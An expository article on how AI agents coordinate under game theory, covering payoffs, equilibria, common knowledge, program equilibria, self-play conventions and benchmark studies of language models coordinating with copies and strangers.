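# Game-theoretic coordination among AI agents, and how it fails when agents do not know each other's requirements

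## Games, requirements and what agents must know

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on more than one decision-maker. A firm's profit from a price cut depends on whether its rival also cuts, and a driver's safety at a junction depends on whether the other car stops. Economists use the theory to explain how people and firms behave, and engineers also use it to decide how machines should behave, including automated vehicles and AI agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These agents can book, buy, schedule and negotiate for whoever deploys them.

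Coordination here means choosing actions that fit together. Two vehicles coordinate when one crosses and the other waits; they fail when both cross or both wait. In the usual game-theoretic method, each agent works out what every agent should do and then carries out its own part. This assumes that all the agents use the same method and that each knows what it needs to about the others, above all what they want. There is no particular reason to expect either assumption to hold when the agents come from different makers and work for different customers.

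### Games, payoffs and requirements

In game theory, a game specifies the agents, the actions each can take, and what each agent gets from every combination of actions. What an agent gets is expressed as a number called its payoff, and a higher payoff means a better outcome for that agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a very small example in which Ann and Bob each pick one of two actions, and both get 1 if their picks match and 0 if they don't.

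Real agents usually have requirements, such as a deadline, a budget, a goal or a degree of caution, rather than numerical payoffs. Game theory treats all of these as payoffs. A deadline becomes a sharp drop in payoff for outcomes that arrive after it, and a goal becomes a higher payoff for outcomes that meet it. A budget can be treated the same way, even though it limits what an agent can do and not what it likes. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) that an action an agent cannot take is equivalent to one that it can take but that always brings a payoff too low to be worth choosing.

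Even how cautiously a car drives can be translated into numbers that a computer can plan with. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) models cars at four junctions in Washington, D.C., as players in a game. Each car tries to hold its preferred speed, keep to its lane, drive smoothly and stay clear of the others. Ten numbers per car, fitted to the recorded paths of 819 vehicles, determine how it trades off these aims. They include its preferred speed, its delay in perceiving other cars, and a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts, which the researchers let range from 10 to 1,000. The model minimises costs where other work maximises payoffs, but this is only a change of sign. The researchers use the game to compute how a conflict at a junction resolves, and do not claim that drivers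 solve games in their heads.

Requirements translate less exactly into payoffs when the agents are language models. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats an agent's objectives as its payoff function. But an instruction such as "find the cheapest flight that lands before noon" implies a ranking of outcomes without giving numbers, and it leaves open how much more the user would pay to land earlier. So an agent can have only a vague idea of its own user's requirements even before it meets another agent.

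### The two-slot example

Two agents, A and B, each have one job to run on the same machine. The machine has an early slot and a late slot, and each agent must choose one without seeing the other's choice. A job is either urgent or flexible. If both agents choose the same slot, the jobs clash and neither agent gets anything. The payoffs are the same for A and B:

| Agent's own job | Alone in the early slot | Alone in the late slot | Same slot as the other agent |
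|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Flexible | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each job is independently urgent or flexible with equal probability, so the four combinations are equally likely. Both agents prefer to go early whichever job they have, but an urgent job gains 3 from going early and a flexible one gains only 1.

A strategy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in every situation it may face. For example, "take the early slot if the job is urgent, otherwise the late one" is a strategy, while "take the early slot" is an action.

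The standard test of whether agents' strategies are compatible is whether they form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose agents A and B each choose one action, and let U(a, b) be A's payoff and V(a, b) be B's when A chooses a and B chooses b. The pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if U(a, b) ≥ U(a′, b) for every other action a′ open to A, and V(a, b) ≥ V(a, b′) for every other action b′ open to B. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium because no driver gains by moving to the left alone.

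Applying the test to the two slots takes one more table, with A's payoff first in each cell and B's second.

| A's job | B's job | A early, B late | B early, A late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Urgent | Flexible | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Flexible | Urgent | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

An agent that moves into the slot the other holds gets 0, and every number in the table is above 0. So neither agent gains by moving, and both orders are equilibria whatever the jobs are. Two agents in the same slot are not in equilibrium, because either would gain at least 1 by leaving. The equilibrium test therefore rules out clashes but doesn't determine who goes first. A and B could each calculate the equilibria correctly and still clash because they picked different ones.

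The economist Thomas Schelling described the same difficulty with a couple who lose each other in a department store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a version in which the store has four floors, and Robert and Liz meet if they go to the same one. Any floor they both choose is an equilibrium. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there, but she will go only if she expects him there, and so on without end. They can break the circle with a convention, a shared rule for choosing among several equilibria, such as always meeting at the coffee bar.

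The couple want the same thing, but A and B only partly do. Both want to avoid a clash, and each wants the early slot for itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on cooperation between AI systems, calls such cases mixed-motive. It distinguishes them from fully cooperative cases, where whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the rest, and fully competitive ones, where whatever is good for one is bad for the rest.

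### Stable outcomes and good ones

An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good. Take the second row of the table, where A's job is urgent and B's is flexible. If B goes first the payoffs add up to 4, and if A goes first they add up to 6. Both orders pass the equilibrium test. (Adding the payoffs assumes that a point is worth as much to A as to B, which is a real assumption and is easy to forget.)

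The prisoner's dilemma is a harsher case because agents can fail even when they know each other's payoffs. The game originated with Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes the prison story to Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists. Two suspects in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. Suppose each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 4 and the silent partner gets 0. Each suspect then does better by confessing, whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other stays silent and 1 instead of 0 if the other confesses. So both follow the same strategy, confess, and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Knowing more about each other's requirements would not prevent this failure,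 because the payoffs themselves cause it.

### What agents know about each other

Agents have complete information when every agent's payoffs are common knowledge, as when the two-slot machine shows both jobs on a screen that A and B read together. They have incomplete information when at least one agent does not know another's payoffs, as when A and B each see only their own job. A program can "know" a payoff simply by having the right number in the model it plans with.

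Harsanyi's standard case of incomplete information is a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. He called the private facts about a player its type, a term still in use. In the two-slot example, an agent's type is whether its job is urgent. Harsanyi's definition also includes what the player believes about the others.

Incomplete information, which concerns payoffs, is easy to confuse with imperfect information, which concerns moves. Poker players know roughly what the chips are worth to everyone at the table, but they can't see each other's cards. Similarly, an agent that can't see which slot the other has just chosen has imperfect information, even if it knows both agents' jobs.

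Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class whose students have each heard privately that the teacher will be late. Each student may think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but the news becomes common knowledge.

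The extra levels can affect who gets the machine. Suppose A's job is flexible, B's is urgent, and each agent has seen both jobs. The better order is B first. But A doubts that B has seen A's job, and expects an uncertain B to play safe and take the late slot. A therefore goes early, which is its best reply to a late B. B expects A to give way, so it goes early too, and both get 0. They fail to coordinate because A is wrong about what B knows, even though both agents know every payoff.

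A's choice depends on what A expects B's payoffs to be, on what A expects B to expect about A's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi thought this regress explained why the theory of incomplete information had made so little progress by the 1960s. In practice, people rarely reason through many levels. An open announcement, or a shared screen that each can see the other reading, establishes all the levels of expectation at once.

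### Two assumptions that can fail separately

Game-theoretic coordination assumes that agents share a strategy and know each other's requirements. When both assumptions hold, agents can compute matching plans without communicating. Much of the practical difficulty comes from treating these two separate assumptions as one.

Agents can share a strategy and still take different actions. For example, if both agents follow the rule "the urgent job goes first, and A goes first if the jobs are alike", they will always choose different slots, provided that each knows both jobs.

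Coordination can also fail when the agents know each other's requirements but don't share a strategy. Suppose both jobs are urgent, and both agents know it. A's software breaks ties in favour of A, and B's software breaks them in favour of B. Either rule would work well if both agents used it. Because they use different rules, both agents put their jobs in the early slot and get 0.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, describes an experiment with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The experimenters trained one copy on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on a rule, described as the Indian convention, of pulling over to the left. Both copies were meant to clear a path, but when paired they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.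 GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but its weakness is not the main problem, since the untrained version mostly succeeded. The training had given the two copies incompatible conventions, and neither could tell which one the other followed.

A single wrong belief is enough to cause the reverse failure. Suppose both agents use the shared rule above, under which the urgent job goes first and A goes first in a tie. A's job is flexible and B's is urgent, but A believes that B's job is flexible too. A therefore expects a tie and takes the early slot. B knows that only its own job is urgent, so it also takes the early slot. Both get 0 even though they applied the same rule correctly.

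*Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a general model of this second failure. Each agent knows its own costs, conjectures everyone else's, solves the resulting game, and carries out its own part of the solution. Even if all the agents use the same method, such as Nash equilibrium, agents with different conjectures are solving different games, so their combined actions need not be an equilibrium. *Stability Despite Misalignment* (2026) applies the same model to agents that re-plan as they go. When two simulated agents solve the same game, their forecasts stay close to what happens, but when they solve different games, there may be no single forecast on which they agree.

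Some agents have a reason not to publish their requirements. In the traffic model of *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025), a set of weights in each vehicle's objective represents its driving style, much as in the Washington study. Each vehicle keeps its weights private because revealing them would expose the planning algorithm that its maker wants to protect.

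## How coordination works when all requirements are known

Agents that know all of each other's requirements can coordinate without communicating. Each agent models the same game, solves it by the same method, and carries out its own part of the solution. Their actions fit together because every agent has computed the same plan.

In the two-slot example, A and B read both jobs off the shared screen and apply the rule "the urgent job goes first, and A goes first if the jobs are alike". Suppose A's job is flexible and B's is urgent. A works out that B goes first, so it takes the late slot. B works out the same thing and takes the early one. The other cases go the same way:

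| A's job | B's job | Who goes first | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Urgent | Flexible | A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Flexible | Urgent | B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Flexible | Flexible | A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | | | 3.25 | 2.25 | 5.5 |

The joint payoff is 5 when the jobs are alike and 6 when they differ, which averages 5.5 because the four cases are equally likely. No rule can do better, because both orders yield 5 when the jobs are alike, and the rule picks the order worth 6 over the one worth 4 when they differ. The tie-break doesn't lower the joint payoff, but it leaves A a point better off than B on average.

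### What the agents must know

Economists often wrote that a Nash equilibrium requires common knowledge of the game, of the players' strategies, or of both. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that much weaker conditions are enough. In the simplest case, the players' choices form an equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. This follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium, since a rational player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs.

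Usually, though, an agent has only probabilities for what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call these probabilities the agent's conjecture. Their theorem for two players says that the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know

- both payoff functions,
- that both players are rational, and
- each other's conjectures.

Neither player has to know that the other knows these things, so common knowledge plays no part.

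The proof starts with any action that B thinks A might choose. Because B knows A's payoffs, what A expects B to do, and that A is rational, B can think the action possible only if it is a best reply to what A expects. The same is true with A and B swapped. Each conjecture therefore contains only best replies to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The two-slot example shows why the theorem needs all three conditions. If both jobs are urgent and the agents don't know each other's conjectures, both may go early, each expecting the other to go late. They then get 0, even though both are rational and know every payoff. If B had known that A expected B to go late, B would have expected A to go early and gone late itself.

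If the agents know each other's conjectures and each expects the other to go early, then A believes that B will move into a slot that B expects A to hold. A can believe this only if it thinks B is irrational or has something to gain from a clash. Knowing that B is rational rules out the first belief, and knowing B's payoffs rules out the second. Without this knowledge, both agents reasonably go late and clash in the late slot.

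That an agent knows another's conjecture is a strong assumption. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what the salesman expects from seeing the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, but they caution against making too much of it. For software agents, a shared rule is a more practical source of this knowledge, since any agent that applies the urgent-first rule can compute what the other expects.

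Another limitation of the theorem is that it guarantees an equilibrium in the agents' conjectures but not in their actions. With two urgent jobs, suppose each agent thinks the other will go early with probability 0.8. The expected payoff is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for going early and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for going late. Either action is a best reply, so these conjectures are an equilibrium and satisfy every condition of the theorem. But if the agents go early 80% of the time, independently of each other, they clash 68% of the time and their joint payoff averages 1.6 instead of 5.

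With three or more players, two of them can disagree about what a third will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger's result requires stronger conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. The conditions on knowledge of payoffs and rationality stay the same.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong otherwise. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if they match, and Colin wins if they don't. A third player, Matt, can take a guaranteed 2 or bet on a match, which gives him 3 if they match and 0 if they don't. In equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt should take the 2. Suppose Matt agrees that each shows heads half the time but thinks they match three times out of four.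 He then values the bet at 2.25 and rationally takes it. The players agree on how each player will act, yet the result is not an equilibrium. Without a common prior, this can happen even when everyone's conjectures are common knowledge. With a common prior, it can still happen if the conjectures are known only to a finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows", however large that number is.

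*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) presents a formal logic in which every agent knows how the game works but may not know the other agents' strategies. An agent that doesn't know another's strategy can list the other's possible next moves but can't tell which one it will make. The paper illustrates this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player who knows a partner's strategy can learn about hidden cards from the partner's moves. Some of these moves are safe only if the partner also knows that the player will interpret them correctly.

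Sierra Miranda and Studer also prove that agents need common knowledge of strategies to solve the consensus problem, in which they must all choose the same one of two values. Consensus is harder to reach than an equilibrium in conjectures, which can leave agents unsure what the others will do.

### Improving one at a time

In some games, agents don't have to solve the whole game in advance. They can start from any combination of choices and take turns changing their own choices to benefit themselves until nobody can improve further. The main examples are congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In these games, agents choose from a common set of resources, such as roads or machines, and the value of a resource to its users depends on how many agents use it.

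Suppose four agents share two machines. The fast machine gives each user a payoff of 9 if it has one user, 7 if it has two, 4 if it has three and 1 if it has four. The slow machine gives 6, 5, 3 and 2 for the same numbers of users. All four agents start on the fast machine.

| | Agents on fast | Agents on slow | Mover's payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | | 9 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 21 |
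| First move | 3 | 1 | from 1 to 6 | 9 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 26 |
| Second move | 2 | 2 | from 4 to 5 | 9 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 27 |

After the second move, no agent can gain by switching machines. An agent leaving the fast machine would drop from 7 to 3, and one leaving the slow machine would drop from 5 to 4.

The last column shows why the process has to stop. If n_k agents are using resource k, and S_k(m) is what it pays each user when there are m of them, the potential is

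P = Σ_k [S_k(1) + S_k(2) + … + S_k(n_k)].

When one agent switches, P changes by exactly the amount that agent gains or loses, which was 5 at the first move and 1 at the second. Every improvement therefore raises P. There are only finitely many ways to place the agents, so P must eventually stop rising, and the agents are then in equilibrium. "Potential Games" (1996), by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, generalizes this idea to any game with such a function.

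The potential differs from the joint payoff, which goes from 4 to 18 to 24 in this example. Here 24 is the best the four agents can do. In other congestion games, agents can get stuck below the best joint payoff, although theorists have proved limits on how far below for some classes of these games.

An agent in this process needs to know only its own payoffs and how crowded each resource is. If the agents have full knowledge of the game, each can instead simulate the same moves in the same order and go straight to its final choice.

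The argument assumes that a given resource with a given number of users is worth the same to every agent. Milchtaich (1996) dropped this assumption in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, for games in which each agent uses one resource and never values it more when more agents use it. These games generally have no potential. They always have an equilibrium in which every agent picks a single resource rather than randomizing, but agents who keep switching to their best option may never reach one.

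In Milchtaich's example of such a cycle, three agents share three resources, and each agent's ranking of two of them depends on whether it has to share. Agent 1, for instance, prefers resource 3 to resource 2 when it would have the resource to itself, but prefers 2 to 3 when it would have to share. Each move changes who shares with whom and gives another agent a reason to move. After six moves, all three agents are back where they began, and the cycle can repeat forever, even though the game has two equilibria.

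However, the cycle occurs only if the agents move in exactly that order. Milchtaich proves that from any starting point some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium, so agents who move one at a time in random order reach an equilibrium with probability one. According to *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, the games in which such a sequence always exists are exactly those games in which some scheduler can guarantee an equilibrium by forbidding certain moves.

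When there are only two resources, agents who take turns switching to a better one always reach a point where none can gain by switching, whatever their individual payoffs. In the two-slot example, if A and B are in the same slot, one moves to the other slot and then neither gains by moving again. If both moved at once, they would clash again in the other slot.

### Shared signals

A traffic light coordinates drivers without requiring them to calculate anything. It signals one road to go and the other to wait, and each driver is willing to obey because the drivers on the other road are obeying too. Game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses a definition in which chance picks a combination of actions and suggests to each player its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player,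 knowing only its own suggestion, can gain by ignoring it while the others follow theirs.

A and B could break ties by flipping a coin that both can see, with A going first on heads and B on tails. The agent assigned the late slot knows that the other is going early, so it would get 0 if it disobeyed. The joint payoff is still 5.5, and each agent now averages 2.75, which removes A's advantage.

A signal can also give players a higher combined payoff than any Nash equilibrium. Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two players can each yield or go straight. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best Nash equilibrium that treats the players alike gives each about 4.67. Suppose instead that a random device picks "both yield", "only the first yields" or "only the second yields" with equal probability,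 and privately tells each player what to do. A player told to go straight knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other will yield or go straight, and the two are equally likely. Obeying gives it 6 or 2, an average of 4, while going straight gives 7 or 0, an average of 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 5.

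This works only because the suggestions are private. If both players could see that chance had picked "both yield", each would choose to go straight, to get 7 instead of 6, and the arrangement would break.

A signal can't solve the prisoner's dilemma, where confessing gives each player a higher payoff whatever the signal suggests. Someone also has to provide the signal. Aumann proves that rational players with a common prior always behave as if they were in some correlated equilibrium, even without a signal. But the case above, in which two urgent jobs clash 68% of the time, is also a correlated equilibrium, so the result does not ensure that agents will avoid each other when they need to.

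### Testing whether knowledge is enough

In theory, agents that know the game still need a way to pick one solution, and in some games the solution they reach is bad for both. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models fare in such games. They began with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm, and had GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 that involve several parties whose choices affect one another. GPT-5.1 then turned these into two-party scenarios modelled on six classic games and filtered out the poor scenarios, leaving 1,535. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice.

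Each scenario describes in words the outcome of each of the four combinations of choices. The model receives the scenario once from each side and recommends an action each time, without access to its other recommendation. A scenario counts as a success if the two actions together give the highest total payoff. The 15 models succeeded in 61% of cases.

| Game | The difficulty | Scenarios | Success rate |
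|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to yield, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | A joint risk pays best, but taking it alone pays worst | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Two ways of matching are equally good | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both sides want to match, but on different options | 141 | 47% |
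| No conflict | One action is best for everyone | 28 | Over 99% |

The 39% includes two kinds of failure. By these averages, a little over two-fifths of the failures come from the prisoner's dilemma, where knowing each other's requirements could not have helped. About as many come from the stag hunt, coordination and battle of the sexes games combined, where both sides had been told they would gain by matching.

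The battle of the sexes is the game most like two urgent jobs competing for one early slot. The models matched 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from two agents tossing coins, because both copies of a model tend to insist on their own side's favourite. Failing to recognise the game doesn't seem to explain such results. When Cobben and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to name the game in each scenario, it was right 96% of the time, yet it succeeded in only 40% of the battles of the sexes and 31% of the stag hunts. In the stag hunts, its two copies more often both played safe, reaching the worse equilibrium.

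Giving the models more exact information had mixed effects. When the researchers replaced the story with a table of payoffs, success rose by 18 percentage points in the coordination game but fell by 23 points in the battle of the sexes and by 47 in the prisoner's dilemma, where nearly all the models defected. Success in the coordination game also depended partly on the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first. When the researchers shuffled the options, success dropped by 10.5 points on average, though by only 3 to 6 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

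Cobben and colleagues then tested five rule changes on six of the models, adding a few sentences to the scenario for each change. The added sentences described a message from the other side, a contract binding the other side, penalties for both sides, a payment for cooperating, or advice from a trusted mediator. All five changes raised the overall success rate from 62%, with contracts adding the least (3 percentage points) and the mediator the most (31).

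In chicken, however, crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Each copy of the model read in the added text that the other side would yield, and the best reply to a player who yields is to go straight. Because both copies received this same assurance, both often went straight, and the assurance turned out to be wrong.

The mediator's large gain came from added text that told each model which action to take, always one from a jointly good outcome. The result shows how readily models follow good advice, but gives little evidence about where that advice would come from. The mediator's advice also differs from a correlated equilibrium, since a model told to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma could earn more by defecting.

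The benchmark suits this section because it leaves out private information. The games are symmetric, and the parties meet only once. Some scenarios state only the narrator's ranking of the outcomes, so the model has to infer that the rival's ranking mirrors it. The models give advice rather than act for themselves. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but among these the more capable models did not reliably achieve better joint outcomes. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest at 87%, but Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, scored 81%, higher than every GPT-5 model.

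All these figures come from a model playing against itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired the recorded choices of different models, the average success rate fell from 63% to 57%. The success rates of the most cooperative models fell the most. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas when paired with itself, but its success rate was about 44 points lower when paired with the others. The exception was the battle of the sexes, where mixed pairs did 6 points better because two different models were less likely to both insist on their preferred option.

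## When agents use different strategies, and when identical ones collide

Suppose again that A and B know both jobs and put the urgent one first, but that each agent's software breaks ties in that agent's favor.

| Jobs | A's slot | B's slot | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both urgent | Early | Early | 0 |
| A urgent, B flexible | Early | Late | 6 |
| A flexible, B urgent | Late | Early | 6 |
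| Both flexible | Early | Early | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the joint payoff averages 3, down from 5.5 when both agents used the same rule. Without tie-break rules, two agents that tossed separate coins in a tie would end up in different slots half the time, and their joint payoff would average 4.25. Rules that favor the other agent are no safer. If each agent's rule gives ties to the other, both go late and clash there.

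Neither agent can find the error by checking its own calculation, because the calculation contains no error.

Choosing the rule is itself a game between the two makers. These are the average payoffs, with A's first:

| | B's software puts B first in a tie | B's software puts A first in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| **A's software puts A first in a tie** | 1.5, 1.5 | 3.25, 2.25 |
| **A's software puts B first in a tie** | 2.25, 3.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |

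Both makers want the rules to match, but each prefers the rule that favours its own agent. This is another battle of the sexes, one level above the contest for the early slot. Knowing each other's jobs doesn't help the agents here, since what they lack is knowledge of each other's software. (Developers who choose different priors about other agents' requirements run into the same trouble.)

### Programs that read each other

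One response is to let the agents read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and outputs an action. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a Nash equilibrium of such a game. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the main construction to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

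The construction makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. The program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit it get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

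The program compares text and ignores what the text does, so one extra space in the other program makes it defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two agents, one written in C++ and the other in Python, that defect against each other even though they implement the same idea.

Later programs can cooperate with a wider range of other programs. Some search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. It isn't obvious that two of them would ever cooperate, since each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, but a theorem in logic due to Martin Löb shows that they can. The 2016 paper proves a version of the theorem for programs with limited computing time, and its programs don't need matching text to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust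 Program Equilibria* also finds that different proof-based designs cooperate with one another.

Simulation is a simpler method. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops with probability ε at every step, after 1/ε steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. A player who always defects against this program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.15, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. With more than two players, the basic method fails because each simulation can start several more, and their number can grow without limit.

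Simulation also works on opaque software, because an agent can run a program without understanding it. But the agent still needs access to the program, which a competitor may not allow. Access doesn't guarantee coordination either. In the two-slot example, if A reads B's code and adopts B's tie-break while B does the reverse, they swap rules and both now go late.

### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

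Many agents have no written rule to inspect. They learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. For games with several players, researchers often use self-play, in which the learner practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but in cooperative games it tends to produce private conventions.

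*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why agents trained by self-play can fail to coordinate with agents trained separately. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A self-play learner trains with a copy of itself, so it settles on one of the nine that pay the most. A learner trained elsewhere does the same but has no reason to settle on the same lever, so the two match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Each would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play learners never choose it.

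Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for the general problem of cooperating at a first meeting with agents you were not trained with. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the reward when the two players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Their remedy, Other-Play, maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so any convention about one of them fails in training just as it would with a stranger, and the learner switches to the 0.9 lever.

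The researchers tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. Players give each other hints about colour and number so they can play cards in order, and the maximum score is 25. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and then paired them up, which is called cross-play.

| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
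|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The strangers in the first row learned from the same program and differed only in random starting point and details of network design. Yet one would give a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would read it as "play your second". Other-Play removed most of these misunderstandings while barely lowering the score with a familiar partner. It also helped with humans, as twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

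Other-Play removes only the conventions that break when labels, such as colours, are swapped. One agent learned to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colours are shuffled. The designer also has to supply the list of relabellings. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on, so the designers still have to coordinate, but on much less than a complete set of conventions.

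In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how closely designers must follow the agreed rule. They built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in programming details that independent teams would settle differently, and kept the 11 that played competently with themselves in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. In this game at least, designers could agree to use Other-Play and leave the programming details open.

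Researchers have since found other ways to remove arbitrary conventions. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play to a wider class of relabellings and improves cross-play further. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) uses a method that needs no list of relabellings. The method rewards the learner for keeping its choices random during training, so that early chance choices do not become fixed conventions. The paper proves that with enough of this reward, an idealised form of training leads to the same strategies from any starting point, though in some games those strategies perform poorly.

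Agents trained through self-play don't always coordinate worse with agents trained separately. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared five separately trained sets of simulated drivers and found that they drove about as well with each other as with their own copies. Driving may leave less room for private conventions than card games do.

### Language models meeting strangers

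Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might already share conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with very small games. In one of them, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing any points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they had agreed on what the light means, they would earn 10. Without an agreement, removing the wall guarantees them 5, while guessing from the light earns 0 on average.

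Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code was arbitrary but then decided that a light usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention. As text agents, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games that Hayler and colleagues tried. Agents that wrote programs to play the games did no better. Many of them matched animals to signals in alphabetical order, which can work when agents share a language but fails if one reads the rules in English and the other in German, because "cat" comes before "dog" but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

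Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 had been removing the wall in about 75% of cases. When told that its partner was a copy, it did so in about 5% and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal. GPT-5.2 seems to have assumed that a copy would share its idea of the natural code, but it had no consistent idea of what that code was.

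Hayler and colleagues gave agents a short written principle, which was to avoid any action that depends on a convention if an equivalent convention could replace it. Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, the principle also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

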